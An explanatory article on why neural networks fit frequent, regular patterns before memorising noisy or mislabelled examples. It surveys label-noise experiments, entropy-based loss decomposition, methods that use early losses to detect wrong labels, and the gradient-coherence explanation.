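# Why neural networks learn frequent, regular patterns before noisy ones

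## What the claim says, and the terms it uses

Neural networks usually fit regular patterns shared by many training examples before they fit examples that they can only memorise one at a time. A network learning to identify birds in photographs will typically sort most gulls and sparrows correctly well before it fits a gull mislabelled "sparrow". *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) says that deep networks "learn simple patterns first, before memorizing". The networks in that paper classified small images. Other researchers have since applied the idea to language models, and "pattern", "simple", "noise" and "learn" now have several meanings.

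### Training, memorisation and generalisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them until the function's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Say the shopper has bought and tasted 200 mangoes. Each mango is a training example, made up of an input (its colour and softness, each a number between 0 and 1) and a target ("good" or "bad"). The network takes the two numbers and outputs a probability that the mango is good.

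Training starts from random parameters, so the first outputs are worthless. The loss measures how bad they are: it is small when the network gave the right answer a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. Gradient descent works out, for each parameter, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss over the training examples. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Each parameter then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

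w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the parameters, L for the average loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The procedure repeats this update thousands or millions of times, usually with a small random batch of examples at each step. It doesn't separately test whether a change captures something real about mangoes.

Researchers therefore measure two losses. Training loss is the average loss on the 200 mangoes, and test loss is the average loss on mangoes not used in training. (Training error and test error are the shares of wrong answers on each set.) Suppose good mangoes lie in a middle region, neither green and hard nor brown and mushy. A network that finds this region will also do well on new mangoes. This is generalisation, which means predicting correctly on examples not used in training. Now suppose the shopper labelled one good mango "bad" by mistake. To fit that example,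 the network has to learn a small "bad" area inside the good region, which doesn't help it classify future mangoes. This is memorisation, which means fitting a training example in a way that does not help with unseen examples.

Not everyone uses the word like this. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, found no widely adopted definition in their survey, and many papers that use "memorisation" for any fitting at all. The most useful test they list is Feldman's. Train many networks on the full dataset and many more on the dataset without one example, and compare how often the two groups give that example's recorded answer:

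memorisation score = Pr(recorded answer, trained with the example) − Pr(recorded answer, trained without it)

Networks trained with the wrongly marked mango label it "bad" nearly every time, and networks trained without it almost never do, so its score is close to 1. Both groups label an ordinary ripe mango "good", so its score is close to 0. The score does not quite match the definition above. The blog essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of a penguin, which is unlike other birds in many ways. A network may have to fit the penguin individually, which gives it a high score, but doing so may protect what the network has learned about ordinary birds.

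The research began with a puzzling result in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which found that standard image classifiers can fit completely random labels with zero training error, while their test error stays at chance. The same networks generalise well when the labels are real, so limited capacity to memorise cannot explain why they generalise. One possible explanation is the order in which they learn things.

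### Three kinds of noise

Researchers use "noise" for at least three things, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

Label noise means replacing training targets with wrong or random ones, so real mangoes get made-up verdicts. Input noise means replacing training inputs with random values, so the verdicts stay but the colour and softness come from a random number generator. Arpit and colleagues used both, calling them randY and randX respectively. In both cases, inputs are paired with targets by chance, but the pairing is fixed. Zhang and colleagues point out that the random labels stay the same on every pass through the data, which allows a network to fit them eventually.

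Targets can also be uncertain even when every label is correct. Two mangoes with the same colour and softness may taste different, because taste also depends on other things. Even the best possible classifier therefore gets some share of mangoes wrong, say one in ten. If a network reaches zero error on its training mangoes, its test error must exceed its training error by at least one in ten, as Sterkenburg and colleagues observe, and no amount of extra data closes that gap.

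Language is full of this third kind. After "she opened the" may come "door", "letter", "window" or many other words. If exactly the same context recurs with different continuations, no function of that context can match them all, and the best a model can do is give each continuation a probability in proportion to how often it occurs. But most longer contexts occur only once in the training data, so a network can memorise what came next, much as it memorises a wrong label.

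### The part of the loss that no model can remove

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or characters. A training example is a context together with the token that follows it. For each context the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, one eighth costs 3 bits, and certainty costs nothing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why bits are the right unit: the loss is the length of the message that would transmit the token to someone who has the same model. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report "nats". Dividing by ln 2, about 0.69, turns nats into bits.)

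Entropy measures how much uncertainty a probability distribution contains. If outcome y has true probability p(y), the entropy is the sum of p(y) log₂(1/p(y)) over all outcomes. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token once the context is known. It enters the loss as follows. In one context, with true probabilities p and model probabilities q, the expected loss is

Σ p(y) log₂(1/q(y)) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)) + Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y))

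The first sum on the right is the entropy, and the model does not appear in it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when q matches p exactly. Averaged over contexts, this gives

cross-entropy loss = conditional entropy + excess loss

*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) derives this identity for next-token prediction. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the first term with the loss of the best possible predictor, so training can reduce only the second term.

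In a long record of fair coin flips, the best prediction for each flip is a probability of one half for heads and one half for tails, whatever came before. A model that makes this prediction has a loss of 1 bit per symbol, which equals the entropy, so its excess loss is zero. A model that gave heads a probability of 0.9 would have an expected loss of about 1.74 bits per symbol, of which 0.74 would be excess.

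In the sequence ABABAB, each symbol determines the next, so the conditional entropy is zero. An untrained model that gives A and B equal probability again starts with a loss of 1 bit, but the loss falls towards zero as the model learns the alternation. When the model gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.9, its loss is about 0.15 bits. Unlike the coin-flip model, it can still improve, even though its loss is already far lower.

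A model can have high loss on data it has learned as well as possible, so a comparison between two kinds of data has to use excess loss, the amount above the lowest possible loss. Learnability here means how quickly and how closely a given model approaches that minimum on a kind of data. By this measure, coin flips are about as learnable as data can be. They contain no pattern to find, so a model that starts out predicting even odds already has the lowest possible loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates the unpredictable content of data from the structure that a learner can extract. Random bits have the most unpredictable content possible and almost no extractable structure, while an alternating sequence has very little of either.

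The floor applies only to the expected loss on fresh data. A network trained repeatedly on the same thousand flips can push its training loss well below 1 bit by memorising them, but this does not improve its predictions of new flips. The floor also depends on how much context the model can see, as *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) makes explicit. If the model can't see the previous symbol, ABABAB is as unpredictable as a series of coin flips.

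Nobody knows the exact conditional entropy of real text, so researchers often use artificial languages for which they can calculate it. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, built one from 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every string has one token from each of categories A to E, in that order, plus a token from category U at the beginning or the end. A model that has learned nothing needs 6 log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per string. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in the training data, needs 1 + 6 log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits. A model can get below that figure on the training strings only by memorising.

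Wang and colleagues trained three small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and tracked their loss on training strings and on held-back strings. At first both losses fell together towards 20.93 bits. Later, the two larger models' loss fell below that level on training strings and rose on held-back strings, while the smallest model stayed near 20.93 bits on both. This is the order the claim predicts, but the experiment's design favours it. The training set contained one million of the two million grammatical strings, so memorising exactly which ones it contained would save only one further bit per string, compared with the 14.51 bits saved by learning the grammar.

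### Frequent, deterministic and simple

ABABAB is frequent, deterministic and simple all at once, which makes it a poor guide to which of the three properties matters.

Pattern frequency is the share of training examples in which a pattern occurs. A deterministic pattern is one in which the context fixes the target completely. In English spelling, "u" nearly always follows "q", but "q" is one of the rarest letters, so this pattern is nearly deterministic but rare. The word "the" is extremely common, but many different words can follow it. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a model that predicts each word from the previous one alone. In this model, how fast gradient descent learns what follows a word depends on how frequent that word is, whether or not the continuation is predictable. Learning a rare pattern is also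 easy to miss on a loss curve. Donoway and colleagues calculate that a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of the data lowers the average loss by only π × Δ, so a rule that saves 4 bits on one token in a thousand lowers it by 0.004 bits.

A deterministic rule can also be complicated. Computers make "random" numbers by expanding a short seed into a long string of bits. The seed determines every bit, so a long string has close to zero entropy per symbol. But if the generator is cryptographically secure, no learner with a realistic amount of computing time can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Finzi and colleagues treat this case in detail. The learner's loss stays near 1 bit per symbol, and almost all of it is excess loss. A large excess loss may therefore mean that the model is badly trained, or that no practical model could find the rule.

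"Simple" is the hardest of the three words to define. Sterkenburg and colleagues warn that the length of a rule's description depends on the encoding, so a rule that is short in one encoding can be long in another. A rule can also be simple by one measure and complex by another. Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, takes one line to describe, but it is about as complex as possible when measured by sensitivity to the input, because changing any single bit reverses the answer. Simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn simpler functions, therefore has a definite meaning only when the measure of simplicity is stated.

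### Three meanings of "learned more readily"

The claim that networks learn regular patterns more readily than irregular ones may mean that they learn the regular ones earlier. Within one training run on one dataset, the learning time of an example or token is the point at which its loss makes its main drop.

It may instead mean that frequent, regular patterns need fewer examples, which has to be tested by comparing datasets of different sizes. Donoway and colleagues describe an idealised learner with m candidate rules that sees one example only a single rule fits. That example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule. With 1,024 candidates, that is ten bits, even if the answer in the example is only a yes or no. So one example can be enough to identify a rule, but this doesn't tell us how many steps of gradient descent a network takes to learn from it.

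Confusing these two senses can make findings seem to conflict when they may not. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. Wang and colleagues found that models generalise from the start, and present this as evidence against that claim. The findings can both be true because the two studies made different comparisons. Morris and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, and found that memorisation gave way to general patterns once there was more data than the model could store. Wang and colleagues followed models through a million training steps on datasets of one size.

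Finally, the speaker may mean that networks recall regular text verbatim more easily. But a model can sometimes reproduce predictable text without having memorized it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can do the arithmetic will produce all 31 digits without having stored them. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) call it "reconstruction" when a model exactly completes a counting or repeating sequence, and note that it could do so even if the sequence had never appeared in training. They distinguish this from the "recitation" of text with many duplicates in the training data and the "recollection" of rarer text.

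The size of the effect depends on the length of the passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages from its training data. It did so about 24% as often for comparable passages from outside that data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary prediction. Models can also learn a pattern long before they can recall the training text verbatim. In Wang and colleagues' artificial language, the models at first assigned training strings no higher probability than unseen grammatical ones. After further training, the two larger models assigned the training strings clearly higher probability.

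## Image classifiers trained on random labels and random inputs

### Networks can fit labels that mean nothing

Zhang and colleagues corrupted the training data of standard image classifiers in several ways without changing the networks or their training settings. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as "truck" and "frog". Some networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Others were multilayer perceptrons, which take the pixels as one long list of numbers and have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Each network had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, or at least 24 per training image.

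Some versions of CIFAR-10 had random labels on all or some of the images. Others had input noise, made by shuffling each image's pixels differently or replacing them with random ones. A small version of the convolutional network Inception fitted every training label, random or real. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78% after training on random labels, which is chance level, and 85.75% after training on real ones. Even a perceptron with a single hidden layer fitted 99.34% of the random labels. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning.

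Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. The loss barely moved at first and then fell quickly. Networks fit random images, which have no structure, faster than natural images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images lie further apart than natural images of the same category, which makes it easier to give each one an arbitrary label. With natural images, the network may have to separate two similar photographs of frogs because one is labelled "ship" and the other "horse".

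When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned the remaining signal as well as memorising the random labels. These results come from the end of training, so they don't show which happened first.

### How real data differ from noise

Arpit and colleagues asked whether networks store real data as a list of unrelated items, as they do with noise. They used small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and perceptrons with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits.

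If a network stores examples one by one, no example should be much easier to learn than another. To test this, the researchers trained a perceptron for one epoch (a single pass through the training data) 100 times, each time with new starting parameters and a new order of examples. They counted how many of the 100 networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, many examples were right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. With random inputs, the counts looked like the results of tossing the same biased coin 100 times for each example, so all the examples were about equally hard. The counts for real images with random labels didn't fit this coin-toss model, which suggests that the networks made some use of features the images shared.

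So real examples differ in difficulty from the start of training, but the experiment does not identify why. Arpit and colleagues conjecture that simple patterns make some examples easy. However, a digit might also be easy because it is common, clearly written or far from any other digit, and the counts would look the same.

Their next measure, loss sensitivity, concerns how much individual examples matter to the course of training. For a training example x, it starts from

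gₓᵗ = ‖∂Lₜ/∂x‖₁

where Lₜ is the loss after t training steps. This is the total effect on the later loss of slightly changing each pixel of x, and the researchers averaged it over the steps of training. With real data, a few examples had high sensitivity and most had little. With random data, nearly all had high sensitivity. The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, summarises the contrast: it is 0 when all examples have the same sensitivity and approaches 1 when a few account for almost all of it. It was higher for real data.

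This is weaker evidence than the first experiment. The network had two layers of just 16 units, and its training set was 1,000 digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Reading the measure as memorisation is also a problem, because real and random images gave different results even when every example had its own class and the network had to single out each one. Arpit and colleagues conclude only that the network probably does not memorise real data, or at least not in the way it memorises noise.

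Training time gives a more direct comparison. The researchers replaced varying shares of the inputs with random values and counted the epochs a network needed to reach 100% training accuracy. Adding more examples lengthened training much more when the data contained noise. This would be expected if the network was learning patterns, because a thousand extra real digits mostly repeat what the others already show, while a thousand random images are a thousand new things to store. Larger networks also needed fewer epochs, but extra units stopped helping sooner on real data. The result fits with the small constant factor that Zhang and colleagues measured at a fixed dataset size. However, it compares separate datasets, so it does not show what a network learns first within a single dataset.

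### The critical sample ratio

Arpit and colleagues tracked how complicated a single network's function was during training by measuring the density of its decision boundaries, the places where the predicted class changes. Memorising the mislabelled mango, for instance, adds a boundary inside the "good" region. A slight change in colour or softness would then change the predicted class of any mango close to that boundary.

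An image x is a critical sample if there is another image x̂ such that

predicted class of x̂ ≠ predicted class of x, and ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ r

The second condition means that no pixel differs by more than r. On CIFAR-10, r was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, far too small for a person to notice. The critical sample ratio is the share of images in a dataset that are critical samples:

CSR = number of critical samples / number of images

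The definition does not use the true label. To find x̂, the researchers repeatedly moved every pixel a little in the direction given by the gradient, added random noise to keep the search from getting stuck, and kept the result within the permitted distance. The search can miss a nearby boundary, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

On validation images (those held back from training), the ratio rose during training and then levelled off, whether the training data were real, had random labels or had random inputs. It was higher for both kinds of noise than for real data. When only part of the data was noisy, the ratio rose steeply as the network moved from fitting the real examples to fitting the noise.

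The networks therefore learned functions with few boundaries near the data before functions with many. The number of boundaries near the data is one measure of simplicity, and other measures may give different results. The result also depends on the images used. On the training images, the ratio rose and then fell, because the loss keeps pushing training points away from the boundaries even after the network classifies them correctly.

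### Which labels the network fits first

The 2017 paper's most direct evidence about the order of learning comes from networks trained on a mixture of clean and corrupted data. Arpit and colleagues corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training data and tracked accuracy on clean validation images. When they corrupted the labels, validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell. They conclude that the network learned the general patterns first, then fitted the wrong labels at the expense of those patterns.

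A validation curve shows this only indirectly, because it does not separate the correct training labels from the wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) separated them in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They replaced a known share of the MNIST labels with wrong ones, trained a perceptron with 670,000 parameters for 200 epochs, and repeated each condition ten times. The averages were as follows.

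| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when 10% of wrong labels were fitted | Epoch when 50% were fitted | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

With 40% of the labels wrong, the network assigned 95.7% of the mislabelled images to their true class at epoch 5. It had learned what a 4 looks like well enough to classify a mislabelled 4 as a 4. By the end of training, it had fitted about 98% of the wrong labels.

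This works with 80% of the labels wrong because the correct label was still the most common one for each digit. It accounted for 20% of a given digit's images, while the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, at about 9% each. When Baygorrea and Gomes made every label wrong, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% that guessing would give. "Anything but the true digit" is also a regularity, and the network learned it and applied it to new images. With labels drawn at random from all ten digits, accuracy was 10.1%. Wrong labels can therefore contain a pattern, and a network can generalise from it.

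Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions to one architecture, two small datasets and artificial noise. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, studied larger networks, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They trained most of them for 4,000 epochs, on data that included CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, and compared each layer's response to the same images at different epochs. In many layers, the responses fell into distinct periods that roughly matched general learning, memorisation and the time after the network had fitted all the training data. The periods were clearer in the transformer than in ResNet, and clearer with plain gradient descent than with Adam, a common variant that rescales the step for each parameter. They marked the start of memorisation by eye, so its exact timing deserves little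 weight.

Networks learn regular patterns before noisy ones more consistently than they lose accuracy after the peak. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports an experiment on pictures of cats and dogs, a fifth of which had random labels. Accuracy later fell less in deeper networks than in a two-layer convolutional one. A network can memorise random labels late in training without losing much accuracy, so the lack of a clear peak does not mean that it fitted everything at once.

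Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, report an apparent exception. They trained a network on MNIST with 5% of the labels wrong, using the whole dataset for every update instead of small batches. After the first epoch, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. After the second, it matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the correct ones. They suggest that full-batch updates can give each example in the small noisy group a larger push.

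However, these MNIST figures are poor evidence of memorisation. A network that gives the true digit for only 2.86% of images gives a wrong digit for the other 97.14%. If the wrong labels were spread evenly across the nine other digits, it would match about 10.8% of them by chance, almost exactly what Liu and Lu observed. Their main experiments, on modular arithmetic, give much better evidence that a network can fit wrong labels first, but the rule there is far harder to learn than the shape of a digit.

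Liu and others proved in 2020, for a simplified model, that correct labels dominate the gradient at first, which helps explain why networks fit wrong labels later. What a network has already learned also affects how quickly it fits a wrong label. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, took two trained networks of the same design and trained each further on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network with 95% test accuracy needed 99 steps to fit the wrong label, while the one with 58% needed two. More accurate networks typically fit new examples with correct labels faster than less accurate ones did.

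### Dropout slows memorisation more than learning

Arpit and colleagues also tested several regularisation methods, which are changes to training meant to improve performance on new data. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. For each method and strength, they trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with real labels and another with entirely random labels. For a given validation accuracy on real data, dropout did more than the other methods to reduce the share of random labels that the network fitted. It worked best combined with adversarial training, which adds images altered slightly to change the network's prediction.

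Networks can thus still learn regular patterns under dropout that hinders memorisation, which is further evidence that they fit regular patterns and memorise examples differently. But no network in this comparison had to do both at once, so the experiment doesn't show how well dropout separates correct from wrong labels within one dataset. Regularisation also doesn't reliably prevent memorisation. Zhang and colleagues found that a small AlexNet could no longer fit random CIFAR-10 labels once they added weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. But their larger Inception network fitted 91% of the random labels on ImageNet, even with both dropout and weight decay.

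### Human errors are easier to fit than random ones

In all these experiments a computer chose the wrong labels, usually without reference to the image, and people make different mistakes. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, three per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions. The error rate is 9% when each image gets the majority label, about 18% when it gets one worker's label, and 40% when it gets a wrong label wherever any worker gave one. A companion dataset, CIFAR-100N, has 100 classes and one worker's label per image, and 40% of its labels are wrong.

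The workers' errors depended on an image's appearance as well as its class. Workers often confused trucks with cars, and one kind of animal with another, but swapping labels between similar classes at the right rates would reproduce that pattern. To test whether appearance also mattered within a class, the researchers divided the images of each class into five groups by appearance. If errors depended only on the class, all five groups of deer should have had roughly the same mixture of wrong labels. The mixtures differed, and a statistical test put the probability of such a large difference arising by chance at about 10⁻³⁶.

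Wei and colleagues then trained a ResNet-34 on the human labels and on artificial ones with the same rates of confusion between classes. They counted an image as memorised when the network gave some class a probability above 95%. By this measure, the network memorised images more easily with the human labels than with the artificial ones.

This is because human errors are partly regular. Someone who labels a boxy car "truck" is responding to its shape, and other people will tend to mislabel similar cars the same way. The network can fit several of these errors with one small shift of the boundary between cars and trucks. A car labelled "frog" at random has nothing in common with the next random error, so the network has to fit it individually. Some of the human labels counted as errors are also correct. For some CIFAR-100 pictures of a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish"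 and the worker's is "man".

The difference between human and artificial label errors is the main qualification to the 2017 results. It arises because networks fit what examples share before what they don't, and a label's correctness matters only to the extent that correct labels are more regular. With standard training and 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, test accuracy was nine percentage points lower with human errors than with artificial ones. The gap was about four points at the 9% error rate, and only about one point on CIFAR-100. The 40% version overstates how often people err because the researchers built it by selecting mistakes.

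### The pattern has to suit the network

Whether a pattern counts as shared also depends on the network. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show this with a dataset called CIFAR-Easy. Each CIFAR-10 photograph has one pink pixel near its top left corner, and the label is that pixel's position, whatever the photograph shows. Perceptrons need far fewer examples than convolutional networks to learn this task. Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, which helps them recognise a cat but makes it harder for them to report an exact position.

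With 80% random labels on CIFAR-Easy, the perceptron still reached 97.6% test accuracy, while the convolutional network was at chance. A second experiment instead replaced labels with the class of the object in the photograph. This kind of noise should suit the convolutional network, because predicting it is an ordinary image-recognition task. When half the labels were of this kind, the perceptron scored 90% on the pixel task and the convolutional network 68%. Learning the objects need not account for the whole difference, because the convolutional network also did poorly on the pixel task when the noise had no pattern.

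Li and colleagues define how well a network matches a task by how many examples its parts need to learn the corresponding parts of the task. They measured the networks at the end of training, so their results show what was learned despite the noise, but don't directly show what the networks learn first. Still, a claim that networks learn "the simple pattern" first is incomplete unless it specifies which networks.

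### Using the order to find wrong labels

If a network fits correct labels first, its early losses can reveal incorrect ones. Suppose that after a few epochs, a network shown a picture of a 4 assigns a probability of 0.9 to "4" and 0.01 to "7". The loss is about 0.15 bits if the picture is labelled "4" and 6.6 bits if it is mislabelled "7". Small-loss selection treats low-loss examples as correctly labelled and either discards the rest or uses them without their labels. Co-teaching, a well-known version, trains two networks, each of which selects low-loss examples for the other to train on.

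Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, found that how well loss separates correct labels from wrong ones depends on the type of noise. They used 100 classes from a reduced-size ImageNet. When they replaced 80% of the labels, spreading the replacements evenly across the other classes, the losses of correct and wrong labels were well separated after 40 epochs. The losses overlapped much more when they replaced only 50% but favoured the classes that trained networks tend to confuse. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), where the label errors came from corrupted images, Co-teaching performed poorly at high noise rates while ordinary training remained relatively stable.

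Rare classes cause a different problem. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) includes a test on skin images with 20% of the labels wrong. In the most common class, correctly labelled images had much lower losses than mislabelled ones, but in two of the rarer classes they had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images. A high early loss means that an example doesn't fit the patterns the network has learned so far. The label may be wrong, or the image may be unusual. Small-loss selection is liable to discard the unusual images too, and in medicine these may matter most.

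Methods from 2025 and 2026 still rely on the order of learning, but most no longer use a single loss measurement. *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps four running averages of the predictions for each example, weighted towards different stages of training. If the loss falls from each stage to the next and its two network branches agree on the class throughout, it treats the label as correct. If the loss falls but the branches disagree, it treats the example as borderline and gives its label less influence. If the loss doesn't fall steadily, it ignores the label. *The Blind Spot in 2D Infants' Pose Estimation* (2026) applies a similar idea to the marked positions of infants' body joints. It groups the loss histories of individual joints to find suspect annotations, so nobody has to choose a cut-off in advance.

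According to *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026), selecting the examples with the lowest losses in each batch wrongly assumes that every batch has the same share of label errors, while ranking the whole dataset requires at least one extra pass through the network per epoch. The paper's method replaces the usual unbounded loss with a bounded measure of disagreement, so that one threshold can work for all batches.

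A second source of evidence can help retain some correct labels that are hard for the classifier to learn. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) uses food photographs with accompanying text, and half of the labels are wrong. About 11% of the correctly labelled examples had losses above the median for the whole training set, so small-loss selection could discard them. The REFINE method, which also checks labels against the image and the text separately, kept 56% of these examples. For most of those, only one of the separate checks supported the label.

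How well each of these refinements works still depends on the network's architecture. Li and colleagues tested DivideMix, which treats examples with unreliable labels as unlabelled, on CIFAR-10 with 80% random labels. It raised the test accuracy of a convolutional network from 27.5% to 91.2%, but that of a perceptron only from 32.5% to 34.4%.

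## Why gradient descent fits frequent, predictable patterns first

### Gradients that agree add up

Gradient descent combines training examples only by averaging their gradients. Each example pushes every parameter up or down, and the parameter moves by the average push. If a thousand photographs of gulls push a parameter the same way, it moves quickly. A photograph of a gull labelled "sparrow" needs a change that helps no other example, so only its own push, divided by the size of the training set, contributes to that change. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that this averaging is why networks generalise on real data even though they can also fit random data.

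*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates the argument with a linear model that has six inputs and four training examples. Each example has one private input, which is zero in the other three, and all four share the sixth input. Each nonzero input has the same sign as the target, which is 1 or −1. The average gradient has a magnitude of ¼ for each private weight and 1 for the shared weight, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. By the time the model fits all four examples, the private weights have reached 0.2 and the shared weight 0.8. For a new example with a target of −1, the model then predicts −0.8 from the shared input alone. In a "random" version of the dataset, without the shared input, each private weight has to grow to 1. This takes five times as long, and the prediction for the new example is 0.

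Pictures with random labels still share features, but their gradients for those features mostly cancel. Suppose 10,000 pictures share a feature. If they all have the same label, all 10,000 gradients push the weights for that feature the same way. If a coin flip chose between two labels for each picture, about 5,000 push each way, and one side typically outnumbers the other by only about 100.

Chatterjee and Zielinski measured how much the gradients of different examples agree in real networks. Their measure, coherence, estimates how many examples in a sample benefit when gradient descent takes a step for one of them, including that one. In a sample of 50,000 images, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a coherence of around 20 while its loss was falling. When they replaced the images with random pixels, coherence usually stayed below 5. However, AlexNet, an older network, reached 40 on random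 pixels. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that the gradients in its first layer were still almost unrelated, and argue that this layer did the memorising. They may be right, but this is weak support for the theory because they picked out the layer after seeing the results.

Their experiments that changed the training procedure are more convincing. In one, they split each batch into three parts, averaged the gradients within each part, and updated each parameter using the median of the three averages. A single unusual example affects only one of the averages, so the median tends to discard its effect. When they replaced half of the ImageNet pictures with noise, this procedure fitted the real pictures well but did not fit the noise. Ordinary training fitted both, though it fitted the noise later.

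They also help to explain why some examples are reliably easy to learn, which Arpit and colleagues observed in 2017 without identifying the cause. Chatterjee and Zielinski collected ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-50 reliably learned early or late, then trained networks on one picture at a time. The early pictures took about as many steps to fit as the late ones. Networks fit them faster only when training on them alongside other early pictures, so their similarities made them easy to learn.

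*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that this reasoning holds only at the very beginning of training, because a few difficult examples have a large influence on the gradient once the network classifies ordinary ones correctly. This is a fair objection to coherence as a theory of all of training, but it doesn't count against the order of learning, which depends on this change in influence.

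### When wrong labels take over

Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) that the change occurs even in a linear classifier. Their data form two round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, one centred on v and the other on −v, where v is a vector of length 1. The ideal classifier only checks which side of the midpoint a point lies on along v. They replace the labels of a share Δ of the points with coin flips, so with Δ = 0.4, about 20% of all labels are wrong.

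For each class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is the position of point i, qᵢ is the probability the model gives the class, and yᵢ is 1 if the point is labelled with that class and 0 otherwise. Each point therefore pushes the weights in proportion to the model's error on it. At the start, every probability is one half, so every error has the same size. The 80% of points with correct labels push the weights along v and the other 20% push them back, so the net push is 60% of what it would be if every label were correct. In other directions, the points deviate from their centres at random, so their pushes mostly cancel.

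If the model gives each point's true class a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.1 on a correctly labelled point and 0.9 on a mislabelled one. Out of 100 points, the 80 correct ones contribute a total of 8 and the 20 wrong ones contribute 18, so the mislabelled points now have more influence. The two totals balance when the probability is 0.8, the share of labels that are correct. Above that probability, moving further along v would raise the training loss. The model can then lower the loss only by memorising, which means using the random deviations that distinguish individual mislabelled points from their neighbours.

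The theorem makes this precise for clouds that are tight enough, when the number of dimensions is between 1 − Δ/2 and 1 times the number of examples. As both numbers grow, it becomes almost certain that training goes through two stages. In the first, the updates point close to v, and the classifier gets better at identifying the true class of mislabelled points, so errors shrink on correctly labelled points and grow on mislabelled ones. By the end of the second, the classifier has memorised every wrong label. The proof doesn't rely on hidden layers or on a preference for simple functions.

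Liu and colleagues then used the mechanism to design a training method for deep networks. It adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with the network's own earlier predictions. The term maintains the gradient from correctly labelled examples after the network has fitted them, and counteracts the gradient from mislabelled ones. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped eventually memorised the wrong labels without this term, but not with it.

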